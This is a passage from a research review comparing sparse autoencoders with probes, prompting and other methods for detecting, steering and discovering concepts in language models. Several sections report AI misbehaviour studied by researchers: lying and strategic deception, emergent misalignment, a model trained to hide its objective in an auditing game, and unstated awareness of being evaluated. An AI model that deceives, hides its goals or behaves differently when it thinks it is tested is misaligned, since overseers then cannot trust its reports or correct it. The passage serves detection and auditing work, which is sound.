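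The case for the dictionary is stronger when labels are scarce. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 20 examples, even a random one. An atom has no weights to adjust, so it can't be fitted to the labels. If the 20 labels were coin flips, the chance that a given atom was active on exactly the positive examples would be about one in a million. The chance that any atom in a dictionary of 16,384 matched would be under 2%. An atom that matches 20 real labels is therefore probably related to the concept, though the dictionary may not contain one.

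Wrong labels should also do less damage, because the SAE learned its atoms without labels. An atom that represents the concept itself should keep working when the language or format of the data changes. A person can also read the descriptions of the atoms in a classifier, but can't interpret 3,584 weights that way.

Scarce labels are a practical problem for monitoring, because a developer may have thousands of examples of good behaviour and only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) partly remedied this without a dictionary by training probes on all the negative examples instead of a balanced set. With one to ten positive examples, this raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for detecting spam and 0.055 for detecting dishonest answers.

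### Anthropic's classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test of these hopes, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on either SAE atoms or raw activations to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

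Classifiers using atoms and those using raw activations performed about equally well. Atoms did slightly better on synthetic prompts if the classifier used each atom's highest coefficient anywhere in the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on the one set of human prompts. Atoms had the clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

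Reading the atoms also exposed a flaw in the training data. One atom with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts. When the Anthropic team added such text to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases the team found by inspecting the raw-activation classifier were much less effective.

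### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for the same advantages on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from recognising an athlete's sport to judging whether a headline had run on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the activation at the last token. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 atoms whose average coefficients differed most between the classes.

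Their main measure is how much SAEs add for someone who already has the other methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first choosing among only the baselines and then among the baselines and SAE probes. Choosing by validation score guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set.

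| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | nothing | slightly worse; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the labels flipped | no gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with new languages, altered names or harder examples | often worse than logistic regression |

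In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The best atom for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the text shifted to French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the atom responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, which explains the drop. They also had a language model read the descriptions of eight atoms per task and discard those that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it, and a third task seemed to need all eight atoms. Most of the loss therefore came from atoms that looked relevant but did not work on the new data.

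The results were more negative than those the team had posted a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, posting as Subhash and Josh, wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they found a stronger baseline. SAEs had at first seemed to do better on some noisy datasets, but only because the team was choosing the best method by its test score. When it chose by validation score, it could not reliably predict which method would do better.

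Something similar happened when the team let the SAE probes use every token in the prompt. SAE probes using only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each atom's highest coefficient over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

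Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this as one reason Anthropic's result looked better than theirs. Anthropic's baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate over the prompt, which is a poor summary because single coordinates usually have no meaning. Anthropic also tested only one topic, which could have been among the few where SAEs win. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing all the differences between such studies to how they combine tokens, since the studies also use different atoms, classifiers and baselines.

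Ordinary probes can also expose bad data, which SAE atoms had appeared to be uniquely good at. In a set of human and AI-written texts, an atom for full stops told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team could have found this flaw with the logistic regression probe, which gave its highest scores to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

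The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One atom responded to many sentences that were labelled grammatical but clearly weren't, and logistic regression picked out similar errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single atom agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did, as one would expect, since it was learned without the wrong labels. But the two methods were about equally accurate over all the examples, so the atom must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

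Subhash and Josh still thought finding such flaws was the best case for SAEs. Finding them was much easier in practice with atoms already described on Neuronpedia, and the pair's method with plain probes might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern.

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post objected that even a perfect SAE could lose this test. The team used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. A concept might correspond to a few atoms at another layer but not at layer 20, where a dense probe could still detect it from many weakly related directions. Someone replied, agreeing that this favours probes somewhat but doubting that it made a big difference. The objection applies less to the living-room atom, which worked almost perfectly at layer 20 until the language changed.

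### Detecting deception

Deception is a harder concept to label, because a model's false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared several detectors in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For one detector, they appended a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

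Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this detector and several others on four kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, including denying knowledge of a secret and hiding knowledge of how to do something hazardous. The follow-up detector's AUROC averaged 0.41 and an ordinary logistic probe's averaged 0.47, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies, but the original probes had learned something specific to the lies they were trained on.

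Moustafa and colleagues found that probes for deception on Gemma 2 27B performed similarly whether they used SAE atoms or the original activations. This result is better for SAEs than DeepMind's on harmful intent, but it doesn't support the hope that atoms would isolate deception more cleanly. What the probes could detect depended substantially on which lies they were trained on, and using a dictionary doesn't remove the need to choose those lies.

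### AxBench

Steering tests a dictionary differently, because the direction has to change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope atoms, so each had an atom that was supposed to match it. A language model wrote the examples, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing detection. The test examples included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

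For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into incoherent text.

The averages over the four layers were as follows:

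| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
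| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

An atom chosen by its description was a poor detector. An atom chosen using the training labels came close to the other methods, but was barely better than a classifier that only counts words. This suggests that many of the concepts were tied to particular vocabulary.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A probe is trained only to tell examples apart, and part of its direction may cancel unrelated variation. Adding the direction to an activation adds that part too. For steering, SAEs should therefore be compared with the difference between averages, which beat them modestly, and with ReFT-r1 and prompting, which beat them by a large margin.

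Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' poor results. The descriptions tend to focus on single tokens, and when one is wrong, the SAE is tested on a task that its atom is unsuited to. Prompting also has an advantage largely unrelated to representations, because developers train chat models to follow written instructions.

### Removing knowledge

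Unlearning can be seen as steering in reverse. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. They chose atoms that were common in text about the subject and rare in ordinary text, and forced each one to a negative value whenever it was active. Setting the atoms to zero instead had no useful effect. They tested only questions the model had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, so lucky guesses would not count as knowledge.

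The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and preserve them elsewhere. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method removed a similar amount of knowledge but did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography. But it added less error than RMU when the model predicted ordinary web text.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the atoms' directions mattered by keeping the same atoms as triggers but pushing the activations along the directions of randomly chosen atoms. Unlearning became much less effective in Gemma 2 2B but not in the older Gemma model. In the older model, the SAE may mostly have been detecting the subject, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer. The team concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method needed to change substantially.

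### Choosing atoms by their effect

The main reply to *AxBench* is that it chose atoms by the text that activates them, which poorly predicts their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish atoms that detect patterns in the input from atoms that promote particular words in the output. In Gemma 2, the first kind is common in early layers and the second in late ones, and few atoms do both well. Steering with an atom that responds to the word "primary" had no visible effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with an atom that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

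Their output score takes one run of the model per atom. They list the 20 tokens that the atom's direction most favours, amplify the atom while the model reads a neutral phrase, and measure how much more likely those tokens become. They then steer only with atoms that score above a threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the steering scores were:

| Method | Run by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
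| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all atoms | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it did not come from filtering. Their run used different instructions and a different judge, and its unfiltered SAE scores were already well above the published ones. Filtering raised their own unfiltered score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They copied the other methods' scores from *AxBench*, so those methods did not benefit from the new set-up.

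Filtering also drops concepts from the atoms' average, because each concept in *AxBench* has only one atom, while the baselines are still averaged over all 500 concepts. In a separate test, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of atoms, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find its atom removed. Still, the result shows that some atoms steer well and that they can be identified without labels and with little compute.

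If the descriptions are a poor guide, a more interpretable SAE may not steer any better. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026). They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use an atom's description to predict which texts activate that atom, and steering by the *AxBench* score.

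The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active atoms per token, and disappeared or reversed among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then chose atoms by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.52% compared with choosing atoms by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among these atoms, the correlation between steering performance and the SAE's interpretability was about zero. The atoms that steer best are therefore not especially likely to come from the most interpretable SAEs, which weakens the idea that SAEs offer control people can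 understand.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead took their descriptions of atoms from the topic tags that users give posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched tags to the Gemma Scope atoms that were active on posts with those tags. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with the matched atoms scored about as high as the published LoRA result, but lower than prompting. Randomly chosen atoms with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as in *AxBench*.

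Better labels therefore made a large difference, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per forum. This selected concepts that the dictionary represented well, which is easier than finding an atom for a concept that someone else has specified. They also chose the steering strength separately for each atom. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

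### Whether newer models change the ranking

Nearly all these comparisons use Gemma 2, a 2024 model, because Gemma Scope provides ready-made SAEs for it. On Gemma 2, better selection has moved SAEs from well below fine-tuning to near it on the concepts that suit them, but prompting is still ahead. The best recent detection result for SAEs is the tie on deception.

There is little evidence from newer models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested SAEs on Qwen3 8B with an encoder that scores each atom by the angle between it and the activation, so that the activation's length matters less. On eight classification datasets, the score for the best single atom rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, while reconstruction was almost unchanged. This is a large improvement, but without a dense probe for comparison, we can't tell whether SAEs or dense probes do better.

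Another result suggests that sparsity can help without a dictionary. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trained two probes on 900 prompts each to predict whether a request requires the model to use a tool. On new prompts, a sparse probe with 151 inputs based on individual neurons had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe with 94,720 inputs. The dense probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so its lower score looks like the overfitting that SAE probes were supposed to avoid. A fair test of a dictionary on such tasks should therefore include sparse probes on neurons as a baseline.

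### Losses from the dictionary and losses from selection

Much of the SAE's worst detection result comes from choosing the wrong atom. In *AxBench*, the SAE scored 0.247 below the difference-in-means method, and using labels to choose the atoms closed 90% of that gap. But the same labels could train a probe, so needing them removes the SAE's main convenience.

Choosing atoms well does not prevent every loss. The improvement on Qwen3 came from changing the encoder, so the standard encoder had been discarding information that a dictionary of the same size could use. Some information also never reaches the atoms. The Anthropic team trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild, and it did about as well as a classifier on the atoms. Where the classifier on the atoms did worse than one on raw activations, adding this leftover part closed the gap. The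 team suspected shrinkage, which would leave a trace of every atom in the leftover part. DeepMind's probe on rebuilt activations also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, even though it could use every atom.

The living-room atom could belong in either category. The dictionary may have lacked an atom that detects the phrase in every language, or it may have had one that looked no better than the English atom on English training data. Testing all the atoms on a few French examples would show which is true.

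Choosing atoms by their effect improved steering a good deal, but choosing them with detection labels didn't help at all. Combining atoms is still a problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more top-ranked atoms didn't consistently improve steering with any of the selection methods it tested. Beyond some point, atoms with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

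There may also be a limit to what selecting single atoms can achieve. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual atoms from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. In three SAE designs, few atoms changed the predictions in the same direction each time. Atoms linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Atoms linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had scattered effects because the right output depends on which word the model has to copy. Such an atom can have a clear description and affect the model's answer, yet adding more of it will not push the output towards any particular concept.

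## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

Comparisons of detection and steering begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why SAEs have done badly in these comparisons. Other tasks require the method to find the concept. For example, a publisher might want to know what makes people click on a headline, without having an answer in mind. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise. Peng and colleagues still call it unknown, because the publisher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

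A dictionary can be good at suggesting concepts even if its atoms are unreliable detectors. Suppose an atom for surprise responds to only half of the headlines that express surprise. Someone who has read the atom's description can still label the headlines for surprise directly and test whether the label predicts clicks, so the atom's errors don't affect the test.

This check can catch an atom that suggests something false, but it can't reveal a concept the dictionary has no atom for, because nobody will think to test it. That limitation is acceptable to a publisher who wants ten good ideas, but not to someone who wants to show that a model has learned nothing dangerous. Peng and colleagues also accept that a sceptic could agree with the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

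Methods for discovering concepts need baselines too, because people can also find unexpected patterns by reading the data, counting words or asking a language model to look for them.

### Patterns in text

Google DeepMind's team made one such discovery while preparing its test of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues looked at the atoms whose average coefficients differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the best at telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by recognising questions. The two datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the final comparison.

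The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws that way. An even simpler method, listing the tokens that best separate the two classes, would probably have worked here, because a punctuation mark that appears in only one class would be near the top. This example doesn't show that the SAE was necessary, but it was convenient, partly because an SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. The flaw is in the data, so a researcher can look for it with the free SAEs for Gemma 2 before training a probe on a larger model.

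Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested discovery more systematically. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as a restaurant review and its star rating. It has three steps:

1. Turn each text into a single vector with an embedding model, and train a TopK SAE on these vectors. About a thousand atoms are enough, because they need to cover only one kind of text.
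2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the atoms' coefficients, with an L1 penalty just strong enough to leave 20 atoms.
3. For each of these atoms, show GPT-4o some texts that activate it strongly and some that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best predicts which texts activate the atom strongly.

Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome. A second language model labels new texts using only the descriptions, and a regression on all 20 labels then shows which ones predict the outcome.

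Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power the description can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Then

S(description) ≥ S(atom) − (1 − q) / r

where q is the lower of the precision and recall with which the description matches the atom's activity. The number r is the share of texts to which the description doesn't apply or the share on which the atom is inactive, whichever is smaller. Suppose the atom and the description each pick out 5% of the texts, S(atom) is 0.30 and q is 0.9. The description then has an S of at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.19. If q is only 0.8, the formula subtracts 0.21. In the study of headlines, only one of the 15 significant hypotheses had an S above 0.2. For effects this small the theorem guarantees little, so the test on new texts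 is the real evidence.

The study used three datasets to predict which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks on the website Upworthy, how many stars a Yelp review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. The baselines were BERTopic, which groups texts into topics; NLParam, which trains a small network and has a language model name its units; and HypoGeniC, which asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

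| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Headlines (AUROC) | Reviews (variance explained) | Speeches (AUROC) | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 76% | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 58% | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 65% | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 78% | 0.68 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted review ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs gave more specific reasons, such as food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

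Movva and colleagues also used earlier human research as a baseline. A well-known study had listed 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats, and counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUROC to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. One hypothesis, for example, was that the speaker criticises oil companies, where the earlier list had the phrase "oil companies".

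This is the best evidence that dictionaries help with discovery, because the comparison included several serious alternatives and the tests used new data. However, the language-model baselines used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which could consider only a few examples at a time. Newer models can read far more at once, so the gap may be smaller now. The difference in cost should last longer, because NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to label every training text, and HypotheSAEs doesn't. The result also has little bearing on whether a language model uses the atoms as features, because the SAE described text embeddings and would have been just as useful if its atoms were only convenient summaries of the texts.

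Others have built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that researchers can look for concepts that still predict the outcome after controlling for factors they already know about. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the method to find signs of AI-written text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to chatbots' answers, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for further context much more often than GPT-5 does.

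### The cause of a known behaviour

A researcher may know what a model is doing wrong but not why. In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

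The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million atoms on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. It ran the original model and the misaligned versions on the same 44 prompts and ranked the atoms by how much higher their coefficients were in the misaligned versions. It then added each of the top 1,000 atoms to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

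Atom 10 was the most effective. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine atoms concerned sarcasm or satire. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

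Atom 10 also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its coefficient rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

An obvious baseline is the difference between the average activations of the two models. That direction might also separate good models from bad ones and steer them, but it would be a single direction with no description. The SAE split the change into parts with different effects. Atom 10 made the model recommend illegal acts without making it state more falsehoods, whereas an atom for satire led to false statements.

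Someone could have thought of the bad persona explanation without a dictionary, by reading a model's reasoning. The team also trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for bad answers. Its reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning this way, so the SAE was more useful there. The SAE also gave the team a direction they could use to test the idea.

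The search relied on prompts already known to bring out the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without them, using only the examples used to retrain the models. The toxic persona and three sarcasm atoms were still among the top 100, so someone who read all 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. But the steering step still requires a known behaviour to measure, and the team doesn't know how to replace that step when the behaviour is unforeseen.

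### An auditing game

In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic created a test for discovery, in which auditors investigate a model that its developers have given a hidden objective. The developers first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 strange preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. To succeed, an auditor has to find the objective behind all the strange behaviour, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models favour.

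SAEs helped auditors win by leading them from the odd behaviour to the training documents that explained it. In a later version, AI agents acting as auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This suggests that the SAE was a complicated form of semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, and an auditor with access to the training data can search it directly.

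Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the game with a new agent and an SAE trained only on general text. Agents that could search the pretraining data often looked for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate in any set-up. It had an atom for chocolate in recipes but didn't reveal the idea connecting the separate quirks.

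Marks argues that a strong baseline can count against interpretability as a whole, not only against SAEs. That argument applies to this result, because searching the training data doesn't use the model's internals. Examining what a plain probe responds to is arguably interpretability too, so success with that method counts against SAEs but not against the field.

Outside auditors usually can't see a developer's training data, so they can't search it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, adds that the data responsible for a behavior may be extremely rare, or that no particular documents may be responsible. The success of search in the game is therefore good evidence that auditors don't need SAEs when an incriminating document exists and they can search for it.

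### A suspicion without labels

Sometimes a researcher suspects that a particular concept is at work but can't train an ordinary probe for it, because they have no labelled examples. The concept still counts as known by Peng and colleagues' definition, which implies that SAEs should be at a disadvantage even in this case.

Awareness of being evaluated in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one such case. To suppress it, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that, according to Nanda, was the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Computing that difference doesn't require a dictionary. The researchers probably didn't need one to suspect the awareness either, since recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. SAEs therefore deserve little credit for this result, but it is also weak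 evidence against using them for discovery, because the researchers already knew what to look for and could describe it in a pair of prompts.

Some concepts are harder to isolate with prompts. Marks gave the example of a model that tells people either what it believes or what it thinks they believe. When people are right, both kinds of model give the same answer. When people are wrong without knowing it, they can't label the correct answer. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay in problems of this type, where the available data can't be used to distinguish two explanations, and only about 35% in finding problems nobody had anticipated.

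SHIFT, a method that Marks helped develop, shows how a dictionary might help. The researchers had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, but it relied on gender, which was linked to profession in its training data. By reading the atoms that the classifier used, they could remove those related to gender without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Later, a simpler technique based on deleting words also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, though he still thought few other methods could solve them even in principle. Someone replied that such problems might rarely arise, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing examples.

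Success therefore correlates more closely with whether labels are available than with whether the concept is known. A pair of prompts may be enough labelling for a simple direction to work well. If nobody can write such a pair, reading the atoms is reasonable to try even for a known concept, but the evidence so far that it beats other methods comes from easier problems.

### Averaging over a turn

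Reading atoms becomes impractical for long conversations because an ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. A 300-token reply with 50 active atoms per token produces 15,000 coefficients, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and training an SAE on the averages. The same reply then has 50 active atoms in total.

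In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest atoms in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. But the turn-averaged atoms might respond to any puzzle of a type that models often get wrong, even when the answer is right. Replacing 95 with 88 and seeing whether they switch off would test this.

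Der and colleagues compared the two SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given a list of active atoms, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged atoms 77% of the time. Averaging loses specific phrases but makes the general character of a turn easier to see. The results are preliminary, and a judge's preference doesn't show that an auditor would find more problems.

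### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the sparse code with a passage of text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation h in words. A second copy, the reconstructor, reconstructs h from the description alone. Both are trained to minimize the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it to summarise the text leading up to the activation, then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the first stage.

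Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed list of atoms, so it can express a combination of ideas for which no single atom exists. In the auditing game, agents with NLAs found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without NLAs they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as an SAE. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study, although its own training text did not mention the study. This gave it an advantage over the SAE. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that text is a better bottleneck than a sparse code. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive, and even the best agents failed in most attempts.

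NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is strong confirmation because it doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

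Such checks are necessary because NLA descriptions often contain fabrications. One description of a short poem about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. In tests, claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These tests cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, and there is no such record of what a model believes.

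The two copies could also develop a private code in which words lose their ordinary meaning. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's description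 suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers then used a method that traces the effects of sparse atoms, and found that an atom for numbers ending in 91 had influenced the reply. Dictionaries can therefore be used to check hypotheses that came from an NLA.

Researchers also used NLAs to look for cases where a model is aware that it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. The NLAs indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody knows the true rate, so the researchers changed the tests in ways that should affect it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measured rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. These results support comparisons between tests, but not the percentages themselves. The method counted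 a whole transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness, so sampling more tokens would probably raise the percentages.

The main practical drawback of an NLA is that it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it too slow to run on every token of a long transcript. An SAE can process far more text, and because its atoms stay the same, a researcher can compare how often an atom occurs in two models or two datasets.

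### Activation oracles

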